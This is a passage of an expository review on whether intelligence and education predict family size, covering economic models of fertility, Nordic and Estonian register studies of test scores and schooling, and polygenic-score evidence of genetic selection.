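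Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui extend the model to two periods so that it also predicts where the gradient should be steep and where it should be flat, which makes the theory easier to test. In the first period, people divide their time between education, children and a basic job. In the second, their wage depends on their education multiplied by their human capital, the skills and traits that employers pay for. They cannot borrow. When σ is slightly below 1, the model predicts that people with more human capital have fewer children. The difference is smaller among people with higher wages or more education, and among those who have no children until the second period. It is larger when children take up more of a parent's time, as they do for single parents.

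Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui report all these patterns in British genetic data, but they found the differences between groups before offering the model to explain them, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the patterns in advance. The prediction about high wages also depends on whether pay rises are measured in absolute or percentage terms. In the one-period version with σ = 0.8, raising the wage from 1 to 1.5 lowers the number of children by 0.50, and raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowers it by 0.38. But a second 50% rise, from 1.5 to 2.25, lowers it by 0.55, so the effect grows in percentage terms.

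### Why mothers bear most of the cost

The same equations apply to women and men, but b, the time that a child takes from paid work, can differ between them. If mothers do nearly all the childcare, b is large for them and close to zero for fathers, so a rise in a man's wage acts almost entirely through the income effect. The theory then predicts that higher pay for men raises fertility, while higher pay for women may lower it.

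The evidence on men's earnings is fairly good. In their survey of the field, *The economics of fertility*, Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023) report that fertility usually rises when men's incomes go up for reasons outside the couple's control. The studies behind this typically hold the wife's wage constant, which matters because well-paid men tend to marry well-paid women. The effect of men's income also explains why Becker found more children in the richer families among his consumer-magazine subscribers, since a single-earner family can have a higher income without the mother losing any pay by staying home. A positive effect of men's earnings would also fit the finding that the lowest-scoring Swedish conscripts have the smallest families.

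For women, economists have concentrated on the child penalty, the fall in mothers' earnings relative to fathers' after a first birth. They cannot observe what a mother would have earned without a child, so they estimate it from people of the same age who have not had one yet. *Identification of Child Penalties* (Leventer, 2026) uses Israeli tax and population records covering 374,000 mothers and 320,000 fathers to show why this method goes wrong. Parents who waited longer to have children already scored better on measures linked to earning power. Their pay would have grown faster in any case, so it is a poor guide to what younger parents would have earned without children.

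Researchers try to cancel the error by comparing mothers' percentage losses with fathers'. According to Leventer, the estimated gap is still too small because both percentages are shares of an inflated estimate of what the parents would have earned without children. For people who had their first child at 26, the corrected penalty five years later was 24–51% larger than the usual estimate. Parenthood accounted for 84% of the earnings gap between these mothers and fathers in the year of the birth, and for 59% among those who became parents at 30. Other causes of unequal pay have had longer to operate by 30, so the lower share does not mean that waiting saves women money.

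A break from work can cost more than the pay missed during it. Willis noted that the more a woman expects to work, the more she gains from investing in skills that raise her later wage. Suppose two women each earn $30,000 at the age of 27, one in a job where pay never changes and the other in a job that gives a 6% raise for every year worked. If both take three years off, the first returns to the same wage, while the second has missed three raises and earns about 16% less than if she had kept working. That gap lasts for as long as the raises continue. Graduate careers look more like the second job, so women in them have a reason to postpone children until their pay rises more slowly, even if they want just as many.

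Women's fertility declines earlier than men's, so a woman who postpones having children to spend her twenties qualifying for a profession may find that men who want several children would rather marry someone younger. A man who does the same has less reason to worry. If women often face this problem, long education reduces some women's chances of having the family they want, an effect that does not show up in their wages.

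Large earnings losses show that children are costly to mothers, but not that women have fewer children because of this. Doepke and colleagues cite research in which recent generations of American and British women underestimated how much motherhood would affect their employment. A cost that women don't foresee can hardly put them off having a first child, though it could put them off a second once they have seen how the first affected their careers.

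### Whether partners will share the work

A mother loses less by having a child if the father does his share of the childcare. Goldin, an economic historian who won the Nobel prize for research on women's work, argues that uncertainty about whether he will is now the main obstacle to educated women having children, because they have more to lose than other women if he does not help.

In Goldin's model a woman with a degree earns ŵ in a graduate job. If she has a child and the father is dependable, she keeps that job. If he is not, she has to take a job that pays the lower wage w. A child is worth K to her, and a proportion p of men are dependable, but she cannot tell which. Without a child she gets ŵ. With one she can expect K + pŵ + (1 − p)w, and this is the larger sum when

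p > 1 − K ÷ (ŵ − w).

Suppose a graduate job pays 3, the other job pays 1 and a child is worth 0.8. A woman with a degree will have a child only if more than 60% of men are dependable. If graduate pay rises to 5, the threshold rises to 80%. Women without a degree earn 1 whether or not they have a child, so in the model they all have one.

In the model, better pay for graduates reduces fertility unless men change as well, but this is partly a result of the model's assumptions. It assumes that a child is worth the same amount, K, to rich and poor women, and that extra money doesn't become less valuable to them as they earn more, so there is no income effect. It also assumes that each woman has either one child or none, so it explains childlessness better than family size.

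Goldin applies this view to the United States after the contraceptive pill. Until about 1972, half of American women with degrees had married by age 23, and most of their jobs, such as teaching and nursing, fitted around children. State laws then began to let young single women obtain the pill. These women married later, and the proportion of women among law and medical students tripled between 1972 and 1982. Women graduates born in 1948 had 1.64 children on average. Childlessness reached 28% among women graduates born in 1955, while among women without a college education it peaked at 17%, for those born in 1964.

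Goldin's model predicts the larger rise among graduates, but so do other explanations. Goldin suggests that the first women to enter these professions in large numbers may have miscalculated and put off having children until they no longer could. Childlessness later fell to 17.5% among graduates born in 1974. These women did not start having children earlier, and Goldin attributes the fall mostly to better reproductive technology. Nobody has measured how many men the women in these generations expected to be dependable, so it is hard to know how much of the rise or the fall was due to trust in men.

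Her international evidence is more direct. Women in Japan and Italy do about three hours more housework and caring a day than men, while in Sweden and Denmark the gap is less than one hour. In 2019 the total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates lasted all her life) was 1.36 in Japan and 1.27 in Italy, but 1.7 in both Nordic countries. Across the twelve countries Goldin compares, the correlation between a larger gap and lower fertility is strong. But she chose six countries because their fertility was very low and six because it was moderate, and leaving out the countries in between tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is. Surveys of couples offer some support that does not depend on her choice of countries. Doepke and colleagues report that partners disagree more often about having a child in countries where fathers do little of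 the childcare.

Critics quoted in Pringle's *Women want 'dads,' not 'duds'* (2026) object that American men have done slightly more at home over the past decade, and women slightly less, while birth rates kept falling. Goldin's model can accommodate this, because the proportion of dependable men that women require rises with graduate pay, and a small improvement in men's behavior may not keep up. But unless someone measures both the required proportion and the actual one, the model could explain almost any trend. Some critics also ask what "dependability" means. Goldin concedes that she does not know how a man could convincingly commit in advance.

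### Paying someone else for the time

Paid care can also replace a mother's time. If parents can buy all the care a child needs at a price c, the income equation becomes Y = W − cN. A higher wage no longer raises the cost of a child, so the substitution effect disappears and better-paid women should have more children. Only the direction of this prediction is useful. With the numbers used in the table and c = 0.15, raising the wage to 1.5 would increase a woman's number of children from two to 5.3, because parents in the model value a fifth child as highly as a first.

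Parents can buy only part of the care a child needs, and whether it is worth buying depends on how the woman's wage compares with a childminder's. Hazan and Zoabi (2015), in *Do Highly Educated Women Choose Smaller Families?*, argue that the American pattern has changed to a U shape, in which fertility falls as women's education rises but turns up again among those with advanced degrees. They attribute the change to growing pay inequality, which made it easier for the most educated women to afford to hire people to do the work at home.

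The World Economic Forum's *Why are highly educated women having more children?* (2015) describes a test of the explanation. The researchers divided the cost of daycare labour by each woman's wage, and found that women for whom care was cheap relative to their wage were more likely to give birth that year. They attribute about a third of the rise in highly educated women's fertility to the change in this ratio. However, the ratio falls as a woman's wage rises, so some of the correlation could reflect better-paid women having more children for other reasons. The researchers checked for this and still found the effect.

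Later estimates are smaller. In a 2021 paper, Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi calculated that cheaper help at home explained 11.9% of the increase in the number of children living with women who had advanced degrees. It explained 16.1% of the fall in childlessness among these women, but only 6.6% of the increase in family size among those who were mothers. Paid help seems to have mattered more for whether these women had children than for how many they had, and most of the change must have had other causes.

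Whether the U shape still exists depends on how fertility is measured. Doepke and colleagues find higher fertility among women with more than a bachelor's degree, but according to Goldin they use a hybrid measure rather than the number of children women had. Using counts from a large government survey, she finds no such upturn among women born in the 1980s. Her counts may be incomplete, however, because the youngest of these women were only in their mid-thirties and the most educated women start having children latest. Goldin also expects graduates' family size to fall again. Births per thousand graduates aged 20 to 44 fell from about 70 in 1992 to 60 in 2019.

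The evidence for the change in childlessness is stronger. In 1990, highly educated American women were much more likely than others to have no children. Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi (2023), in *Highly educated women are no longer childless*, show that this difference has since disappeared. Its disappearance would be hard to explain if intelligence itself led women to avoid motherhood. Doepke and colleagues find the same trend more widely, with fertility now varying little with income within many rich countries. They think that the trade-off between a mother's work and her children still exists but no longer explains most of the differences between families there, because nurseries, nannies and fathers have taken over some of the care.

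### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts that education lowers fertility but doubts that lost earnings are the reason. In *The Obvious-Once-You-Think-About-It Reason Why Education Cuts Fertility*, he points out that educated people lose more earnings when they take time off but also have more money to cover the loss. He writes that massages take time away from work too, and nobody expects educated people to have fewer of them.

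He is right that the theory does not require education to lower fertility, as the case of σ = 2 shows. But the comparison with massages is weak, because a child takes a large part of a parent's working life, while a massage takes an hour and the customer pays mostly for somebody else's time. In the model, the substitution effect grows with b, which is tiny for a massage and large for a child.

Caplan also notes that in American data, holding income constant makes the negative link between education and fertility stronger. A theory in which education works through earnings still predicts this if the income held constant is mainly the household's. Comparing women with similar household incomes removes much of the income effect, which raises fertility, and leaves more of the substitution effect.

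His other explanations are more serious rivals. One is that education changes what people value. Teachers encourage pupils to put academic and career success first, which implies that children matter less. In the model this would mean a lower a, the strength of people's wish for children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reply that when σ is below 1, a makes more difference at high wages than at low ones. In the worked example with σ = 0.8, reducing a by 10% lowers the number of children by 0.66 at a wage of 1 and by 0.73 at a wage of 1.5. If differences in values explained the British results, the effects should therefore be largest among people with high incomes, but they are largest among people with low incomes. This argument will persuade only people who accept the model. A simpler reply is that a change in values does not explain why men's pay rises and cheaper childcare are both associated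 with more births.

In *From the Cutting-Room Floor*, Caplan also suggests that educated parents set themselves stricter rules for bringing up children. Time diaries show that they spend more time on childcare, and he thinks mothers usually decide how a child should be brought up and then do most of the work. This is largely compatible with the economic explanation, because stricter rules increase b, the time each child takes, and that time costs a well-paid mother more. The two explanations differ over policy, since parents who insist on doing everything themselves will not have another child just because nursery places get cheaper.

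Caplan favours a simpler explanation. Almost everyone wants to finish their education before having children, and doing otherwise carries a stigma. The longer women study, the fewer fertile years they have left. Men can finish a doctorate in their thirties, marry a younger woman and still have a large family, which would explain why education matters less for them. This is probably part of the answer, and the two-period model includes a similar effect, since time spent studying is not available for children. But a woman who graduates at 23 has ample time for two or three children, so the norm alone cannot explain why women with ordinary degrees have had smaller families. Childlessness among American graduates also fell by more than a third between the generations of 1955 and 1974 without their starting families any earlier, so late fertility does not "almost automatically" mean low fertility,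 as Caplan claims it does.

The last alternative explanation is foresight. Studying for an exam instead of going to a party takes the same self-control as refusing unprotected sex, so people who are good at one will tend to be good at the other. Education would then be associated with small families without causing them. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested a related idea by controlling for people's attitude to risk, which left their genetic results almost unchanged. However, they measured that attitude with a single yes-or-no question, and caution is not the same as planning ahead. A law that keeps every pupil in school for another year could help distinguish foresight from lost earnings. If the extra year raises girls' later wages, then under the economic theory it could change how many children they have. If foresight explains the whole link, the extra year should make no difference, unless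 school itself teaches people to plan.

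## The view that the pattern depends on sex and country

Many demographers doubt that there is a single pattern. Using official registers of whole populations, they find that people with more ability or schooling may have fewer children than others, more, or about the same number, depending on their country, generation and sex. If they are right, neither intelligence nor education has a fixed effect on family size, and the American studies that dominate the literature describe only one country over a few decades. Their best evidence comes from Scandinavia, where the armed forces tested the cognitive ability of most young men and the authorities recorded nearly all births.

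### Men's test scores in Sweden and Norway

Kolk and Barclay linked military test scores to birth records for 779,146 Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, nearly all of whom had finished having children. The military used stanines, a scale that sorts people into groups numbered 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. By design, about 20% of people fall in the middle group and about 4% in each of the end groups. The lowest group scored below 76 on the IQ scale and the highest above 126.

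The men had 1.80 children on average. The lowest-scoring group had 1.41, while the groups above the middle all had between 1.87 and 1.89. The number of children rose steeply with score at the bottom and barely changed in the upper half. Most of the difference came from whether men had any children. About 20% of all the men were childless, and the share was about 20 percentage points higher in the lowest group than in the middle group. Low-scoring fathers were also less likely to have a second child, but low scorers were overrepresented among the few men with five or more.

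Kolk and Barclay then compared brothers, which removes the influence of their parents' income and education, their childhood neighbourhood and anything else they shared. Compared with the middle group, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children and those with IQs of 81 to 89 had 0.12 fewer. Men with IQs of 111 to 119 had 0.06 more, and those in the highest group had 0.09 more. Fitting a straight line to the data gives 0.07 more children for each additional 15 IQ points in the whole population and 0.15 more among brothers. The figure for brothers is about as large as the one for Wisconsin women, but in the opposite direction.

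The gradient may be steeper among brothers because some families encourage both good marks and having few children. A comparison between families then mixes the effect of ability with the effect of coming from such a family. Kramarz, Nordström Skans and Rosenqvist (2019), in *Skills, education and fertility*, found a similar shift in Swedish registers for women as well as men. Skilled and educated women had fewer children, but most of the difference disappeared in comparisons between twins or siblings.

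Even brothers differ in ways that a register does not record. A serious childhood illness can lower both a boy's test score and his chances of having a family later, and in a comparison of brothers the whole effect of the illness on family size would look like an effect of his score. This matters most in the lowest-scoring group, where poor health is common and the difference in family size is largest.

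The Norwegian study is larger and covers more recent generations. Bratsberg and Rogeberg followed 953,692 men born in Norway between 1950 and 1981, most of whom the military had tested on arithmetic, vocabulary and visual puzzles. High scorers became fathers later but ended up with more children, mainly because fewer of them stayed childless. High scorers were also more likely to have a second child after the first, but among men with two or more children, low scorers were more likely to have another.

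Bratsberg and Rogeberg calculated the selection differential for the 572,029 tested men born by 1971, who had about 1.1 million children. The average score was 4.98 stanines when each man counted once and 5.05 when he counted once for each child. The exact difference is 0.064 stanines, and since one stanine is 7.5 IQ points, this comes to about half an IQ point. A similar figure for Sweden follows from Kolk and Barclay's straight line, which rises by 0.036 children per stanine. Multiplying this by the variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) and dividing by the mean number of children gives

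0.036 × 4 ÷ 1.80 = 0.08 stanines,

or 0.6 IQ points. Retherford and Sewell's differential for both sexes in Wisconsin was about the same size but negative.

If ability itself lowers fertility, the gap should widen as people gain more control over having children. The Norwegian data can also be used to test this prediction. During these decades Norwegians gained access to the contraceptive pill and legal abortion, and many more women went to university. The average number of children men had by 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, and the average age of fathers rose by about three years. If high scorers had made more use of this control to avoid having children, the men's gradient should have weakened or turned negative. It stayed about the same because family size fell by similar amounts in all the score groups. For the youngest men, this result relies partly on estimates of how many more children they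 will have.

Low scorers have their children earlier, so their generations follow one another faster. Kolk and Barclay point out that this makes their numbers shrink faster when families are too small to replace the parents. Suppose there are two groups in which each generation is 90% as large as the one before, and one group has its children at 28 and the other at 31. After a century the first group has shrunk to 69% of its original size and the second to 71%, because the first has gone through more generations.

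### Income and partners

In their second paper, Kolk and Barclay added tax and marriage records to find out why low-scoring men have so few children. They found that income explained part of the gradient. Low-scoring men who earned more than the median had about as many children as high scorers did, but few low scorers earned that much.

Among men with the same income, those with the highest scores had slightly fewer children than average scorers and were slightly more likely to have none. This is the closest the Scandinavian data on men come to supporting the ability view. It could mean that intelligence makes men slightly less inclined to have children, and that the higher earnings of intelligent men usually hide the effect. But when two brothers had similar incomes, the one with the higher score had more children on average. Comparing men with equal incomes may also introduce collider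 bias, since high scorers who earn little are unusual.

Marriage explained much more. Men in the lowest group were about 20 percentage points less likely than those in the highest to have married by 45. Among men who had married, the lowest group had only about 0.1 fewer children than the middle group. Kolk and Barclay conclude that low-scoring men have few children mainly because they fail to find a partner for a stable relationship. Their earlier paper supports this. Low scorers were more likely to have had children with more than one woman, so high scorers had larger families because they had more children with the same partner.

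Marriage is an imperfect measure of finding a partner, however. Many Swedish couples live together for years without marrying, so the unmarried men include some in long relationships. Couples may also marry because they have had a child or are expecting one. Marriage is then partly a result of fatherhood, and it will seem to explain more of the difference than it does.

Women may also be choosing men for qualities that tend to go with a high test score rather than for intelligence itself. At the Swedish military examination, a psychologist interviewed each man for 20 to 30 minutes and rated his social maturity (sociability, independence and responsibility) and emotional stability (how well he coped with stress). In *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* (Peters, 2025), which covered 651,790 men born between 1963 and 1979, those with higher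 ratings were more likely to marry, had more children and were less likely to separate. Comparisons of brothers gave similar results.

Kramarz and colleagues used the psychologists' overall rating alongside the cognitive test. A rating one standard deviation higher went with 0.17 more children and a probability of becoming a father that was 7 percentage points higher. Higher test scores went with slightly fewer children in this analysis, although the link became positive when they compared twin brothers. Part of the apparent advantage of intelligence in Kolk and Barclay's population figures may therefore come from being sociable and reliable.

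Low standing among one's peers may also reduce the number of children people have. Andersson, Dadgar and Shahbazian (2026), in *Does the Bigger-Fish-in-the-Pond Hatch More Fry?*, studied about 726,000 Swedes in their last year of compulsory school between 1990 and 1997. They compared pupils with equally good marks by national standards but different ranks within their own schools. Those near the bottom of their school had fewer children by 40 than those in the middle, and the men were also less likely to marry. These differences remained when the researchers held adult income constant, so low rank may have affected the pupils' confidence or their choice of friends. Being near the top of the school did not lead to more children.

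The least educated men may also want fewer children, but this probably explains little of their childlessness. *Childlessness trends at different ages by educational attainment for men and women* (Jalovaara and Miettinen, 2025) reports that only about 10% of Finns say they want no children, with no clear difference between men and women. Among Finnish men who turned 45 in 2022, 38% of those with only basic schooling were childless, compared with 22% of those with a higher university degree. Unless the least educated men are far more likely than other Finns to want no children, many of them must have wanted children but not had them.

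### Nordic women's schooling

The military tests almost never included women, so researchers have to study women's education instead. *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* (Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues, 2018) compared people born from 1940 onwards in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. It counted the children women had had by age 40 and men by 45. The least educated men had the fewest children in every country and every generation.

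Among Nordic women born in the 1940s, the least educated had the most children and graduates the fewest, as in the United States. By the early 1970s cohorts, the difference had practically disappeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but in Finland women at each level of education still had about 0.1 fewer children than those at the level below. The pattern in childlessness reversed. In the oldest cohorts, graduates were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely than the least educated women to be childless. In the youngest, the least educated women were the most likely to be childless, by margins ranging from 1 point in Finland to 8 in Sweden.

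Most of this change came from the least educated women, whose families became smaller. Graduates' families grew somewhat in Denmark and stayed about the same size in Norway and Sweden. The share of women with only basic schooling also fell, from between 36% and 51% of those born in the early 1940s, depending on the country, to between 6% and 13% in the youngest cohorts. The few who still leave school early are more likely to have had trouble at home or poor health.

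An invented example shows how this alone could close the gap. Suppose that 40 of every 100 women have only basic schooling. Thirty are healthy and average 2.3 children, and ten are in poor health and average 1.9, so the average for the whole group is 2.2. If the healthy women's daughters stay in school longer but have as many children as their mothers did, only women in poor health remain in the least educated group, and its average falls to 1.9.

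This explanation works less well for more recent generations, because the least educated group has stopped shrinking. In *Growing divergences*, Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues (2025) note that the share of Swedish-born men with only basic schooling fell to 9% among those born in 1975–76 and then rose to around 20% among those born in the 1980s. They also forecast how many people born up to 1987 or 1988 will remain childless in the four countries and Iceland.

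Hellstrand and colleagues start from the probability that a childless person of a given age has a first child in the next year. For example, if 25% of a cohort is childless at 40, and 4% of those still childless become parents in each of the next four years, 21% will still be childless at 44 (25 × 0.96⁴). For future years, they draw on past changes in these probabilities in Europe, North America and East Asia.

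Childlessness increases most among people with only basic schooling. In Finland, it rises in this group from 20% among women born in 1970 to a forecast 36% among those born in 1987, and from 34% to 46% among men. In Denmark, it reaches about 35% among women with basic schooling but stays at about 15% among those with a higher university degree. Everyone in the study was at least 35, so most first births had already happened, and two simpler methods gave similar results. However, the forecasts cover only people born in each country, and about a third of 35- to 44-year-olds in Norway, Sweden and Iceland were born abroad. The historical figures also do not separate people by education, so the forecasts depend on the assumption that late first births will follow the same pattern in every group.

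Graduates have many of their children late. Jalovaara and Miettinen found that childlessness at 35 among Finnish women with higher degrees rose from 30% in 2014 to 37% in 2022. Hellstrand and colleagues forecast that lifetime childlessness in this group will stay fairly stable, but this assumes that many women who are childless at 35 will still have a child.

What people study can matter more for family size than how long they study. *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019* notes that, among Swedish women born between 1955 and 1959 who had completed shorter courses of higher education, midwives had 2.39 children on average, while women who had studied the arts had 1.65. This difference of 0.74 far exceeds the gap of about 0.2 between women with only primary schooling and graduates. Women who want children may be drawn to midwifery, or the work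 may be steadier and easier to return to after a birth. Either way, the length of a woman's education is a poor guide to how many children she has unless her field is also known.

### Estonia and the rest of Europe

Women in Estonia still show the older pattern, in which the less educated have more children. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used the population register for everyone born between 1925 and 1977. Women with primary education had 2.14 children on average, and graduates had 1.74. Among women born in 1959, the gap was nearly one child. Men with different levels of education had similar numbers of children until about the 1947 cohort. After that, the least educated men had fewer children than other men, and graduates came to have the most. Over the whole period, graduate men averaged 1.98 children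 and men with primary education 1.64.

Lost earnings do not easily explain the large gap among women. Women born in 1959 had most of their children under Soviet rule, when education brought little extra pay. In 1989, Estonians with a university education earned only 8% more than the average employee, and those with primary education only 3% less. The state guaranteed jobs and provided extensive childcare, so a graduate who had a child gave up little more than anyone else. Meitern and Hõrak use these conditions to explain the relatively small gap in age at first birth, just under four years, between the least and most educated women. But the same conditions mean that pay cannot be the main reason graduates had so many fewer children in total, though long study and different attitudes to family life might have played a part.

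Meitern and Hõrak attribute the growing gap among men to the market reforms of the 1990s, which made education much more valuable and so made educated men more attractive partners. This fits men born in the late 1960s but not those born in the early 1950s, who were about 40 and had mostly finished having children when the reforms began, so something else must have started the change.

Outside the Nordic countries, more-educated women in Europe are still less likely to become mothers. In *Is precarious union formation making it more difficult for women*, Sturm, Trimarchi and Van Bavel (2026) analysed survey data on women born between 1955 and 1985 in 28 countries. In western, southern and eastern Europe, women with more education were less likely to have had a first child by age 35, though in the west the gap had narrowed by age 40. In the Nordic countries, the link was slightly positive but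 too weak to distinguish from zero.

Sturm and colleagues also found signs that educated women in western and southern Europe were becoming more likely than other women to live with a partner. One possible reason is that couples increasingly depend on two incomes, so men also look for a partner who can earn well. If this continues, the least educated women in these regions could have the same difficulty finding a partner that the least educated men already have.

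The older pattern seems to persist in East Asia, though the evidence is much weaker. Kolk and Barclay cite studies in which people with higher test scores had fewer children in both Taiwan and China. *Biological and social reproductive factors and late‐life cognitive function* covers 7,746 Chinese women aged 45 and over. Of those with three or more children, 14% had gone beyond primary school, compared with 40% of those with one or two. The women with more children also did worse on cognitive tests, but they took the tests decades after having their children, and having less schooling could have lowered their scores. They were also more likely to live in the countryside, where China's one-child policy was less strict, so the policy may explain some of the difference in family size.

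### How much family policy explains

Jalovaara and colleagues partly attribute the convergence among women to Nordic family policy. Since the late 1960s, the Nordic countries have offered affordable day care and long parental leave with benefits based on previous earnings, which reduce what a mother loses by having a child. Childlessness among graduate women stayed fairly constant even as their share of each generation more than doubled, so a great many women had both a degree and children.

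These policies probably helped graduates, but they cannot explain the whole change. They were meant to help all parents, yet the least educated women had fewer children than before. Soviet Estonia also had extensive childcare, but its education gap among women was very large. In the United States, where families get far less public support, highly educated women also stopped being more likely than other women to be childless. Norwegian men's gradient hardly changed while the country expanded childcare and lengthened leave, so policy is unlikely to have caused the gradient.

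Jalovaara and colleagues also suggest that money now matters for women in much the same way as for men. A well-paid mother who takes leave loses more income than a cleaner does, but her family may still live comfortably on what remains, while the cleaner's family may be unable to pay its bills. In economists' terms, the income effect has grown relative to the substitution effect. This would explain why childlessness is rising among the least educated of both sexes, even if women's wishes have not changed. The registers do not record what women could afford or how many children they wanted, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

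### Missing fathers and untested women

Registers can miss a man's children if nobody records him as their father. This is rare in Sweden, where the authorities investigate paternity and identify the father in over 99% of births. If all the missing fathers were in the three lowest score groups, which contain about 23% of men, counting their children would raise the average number of children in those groups by less than 0.08. The gap between the lowest group and men with scores above the middle is nearly half a child, and would close only if almost all the missing fathers were in the lowest group. In Finland, 2.1% of children have no registered father.

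The problem is more serious in Estonia, where the register names a father only if the mother reports him. Meitern and Hõrak expect that poorly educated men are the most likely to go unrecorded. The gap between the average numbers of children recorded for women and men grew fastest among the least educated, as it would if more of these fathers went unrecorded over time. Men with primary education would match graduates if they had about a fifth more children than the register shows. Missing fathers therefore probably explain some of the Estonian gradient for men, but nobody knows how much.

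Leaving out men without test scores distorts the results in the other direction. In Norway, only 72% of men born in 1950 had a score, and the figure did not pass 90% until the 1960s birth cohorts. The untested men would mostly have scored low, and they had about as few children as the lowest-scoring men. Including them would strengthen the positive gradient, as it would in Sweden.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns women. The positive selection differential in Norway and the similar figure for Sweden describe only fathers, and half of every child's genes come from the mother. Women's schooling is a poor substitute for a test score, because family size can vary with ability even in a population where it doesn't vary with education. Kolk and Barclay note that Israel conscripts women as well as men, but institutional barriers may keep researchers from using the data.

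School marks are the best substitute so far for tests of cognitive ability. Among the Swedish pupils that Andersson and colleagues studied, women with median marks had about 0.2 fewer children by 40 than women with the lowest marks, while among men the number rose with marks. Women were about equally likely to become mothers whatever their marks, so the difference came from births after the first. Women and men with the highest marks started their families more than four years later than those with the lowest, so a count at 40 will miss some of their children. Marks also depend on effort and good behaviour, not just ability.

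Kramarz and colleagues estimated women's cognitive ability from their brothers' military scores. Women with higher estimated scores had fewer children. But a brother's score also reflects the siblings' shared upbringing, and most of the negative link between women's skills and family size disappeared in comparisons between siblings. The result therefore cannot separate a woman's own ability from her upbringing.

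A rough calculation shows how little it would take for women to cancel out the men's result. The differential for a whole population is the average of the figures for the two sexes, so a gain of 0.5 IQ points among men disappears if women have a loss of 0.5. With 1.9 children per woman, this requires only

0.5 × 1.9 ÷ 15 = 0.06

fewer children for each additional 15 IQ points. Kramarz and colleagues found that Swedish women whose marks were one standard deviation higher had 0.06 fewer children. If marks measured ability perfectly and Norwegian women resembled Swedish ones, the two sexes would almost exactly cancel out. Neither assumption is safe, so it is unknown whether selection on ability in the Nordic countries is positive, negative or close to zero.

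## What genetic studies of education and family size show

Genetic studies can include both sexes, whereas the Nordic armed forces tested very few women. Since 2016, researchers have found that people in the United States, Iceland and Britain with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling have slightly fewer children. They also start their families later, which seems to account for most of the difference.

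### What goes into a polygenic score

People differ by a single letter of DNA at millions of places in the genome. To find out which of these differences, called variants, are associated with schooling, geneticists count how many copies (0, 1 or 2) each person has of one version at a given place. They then estimate how much longer people stay in school for each additional copy, and repeat this for every place. Each variant accounts for very little of the variation in schooling. In Iceland, the most informative one accounts for 0.1%.

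A polygenic score adds them up:

score = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + …

Someone with two copies of a variant weighted 0.02 and one copy of a variant weighted −0.01 gets 0.03 towards their score from those two places in the genome. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used about 620,000 places. They took their weights from studies of 278,948 people outside Iceland, because weights estimated from the Icelanders they were scoring would partly reflect chance patterns in that group. Children usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so the researchers also adjusted the weights to avoid counting one effect several times. They then rescaled the score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

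The finished score accounted for 3.74% of the variation in schooling among 46,079 Icelanders. It therefore predicts any one person's education poorly, but researchers can use it to detect small differences in family size in a large sample.

People whose ancestors came from different places may differ in both their DNA and their schooling without one causing the other. Researchers reduce this problem by statistically adjusting for the main 10 to 100 dimensions of ancestry, depending on the study.

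### From family size to genetic change

Researchers estimate how fast the average score is changing by fitting the straight line that best predicts relative reproductive success from the score. The slope of that line is the expected change in the average score over one generation.

Call a person's relative reproductive success r and their score s. The average of r is 1 and the average of s is 0. A child inherits a random half of each parent's variants, so its expected score is midway between its parents' scores. The average among all the children is therefore the average among the parents, counting each parent once for every child, which is the mean of r × s. The covariance of r and s, a measure of how far they move together, is

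cov(r, s) = mean(r × s) − mean(r) × mean(s) = mean(r × s) − 1 × 0.

The slope of the line is this covariance divided by the variance of s. Since that variance is 1, the slope equals the covariance, and both equal the children's average.

Suppose that half the population scores −1 and has 2.1 children on average, while the other half scores +1 and has 1.9. Relative reproductive success is then 1.05 in the first half and 0.95 in the second. It falls by 0.10 as the score rises by 2, which is a slope of −0.05. The children's average score is (−1 × 1.05 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 2, which is also −0.05.

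This is the Robertson–Price identity. Alan Robertson published a version of it in 1966, in a paper on culling dairy cattle, and George Price published another in 1970. It assumes that new mutations do not shift the average and, in this form, that nearly all children survive to adulthood. The result is a selection differential, but for a genetic score it does not need to be multiplied by heritability, because children inherit the variants themselves.

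The identity holds whether or not the variants affect family size. If a variant happens to be common in a farming district where families are large for religious reasons, it will become more common in the country as a whole even if it has no effect on anyone's behaviour. A negative slope therefore shows that variants are becoming rarer, but it does not show why their carriers have fewer children.

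### American estimates

Two papers published in 2016 used the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows Americans over 50. In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp analysed 3,416 women and 2,571 men of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The slope relating the genetic score for education to number of children was −0.033 among women and −0.031 among men. If the average score fell by this much, about 51.2% of the next generation would be below their parents' average, compared with 50% if nothing changed.

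A fall of this size in the score corresponds to about a week less schooling per generation. But the score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. Beauchamp assumed that genes account for 40% of the variation in schooling, and that the variants missing from the score have the same relationship with family size as those in it. On these assumptions, selection would shorten schooling by 1.3 months per generation based on the women's family sizes and 1.5 months based on the men's. The margins of error are wide, from about half a month to two months for women and from a third of a month to nearly three months for men. Schooling lengthened by far more than this over the twentieth century.

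Beauchamp's figures also allow a rough check on whether the variants reduce family size only by keeping people in education. One standard deviation of the score was associated with about 0.7 more years of schooling for both sexes, and each year of schooling lowered relative reproductive success by 0.055 for women but only 0.020 for men. If schooling were the only route, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score should lower relative reproductive success by about 0.037 for women and 0.014 for men. The observed decline is close to the predicted size for women but about twice the predicted size for men. The sample of men is too small to be sure that the excess is real, but much larger samples from Iceland also suggest it.

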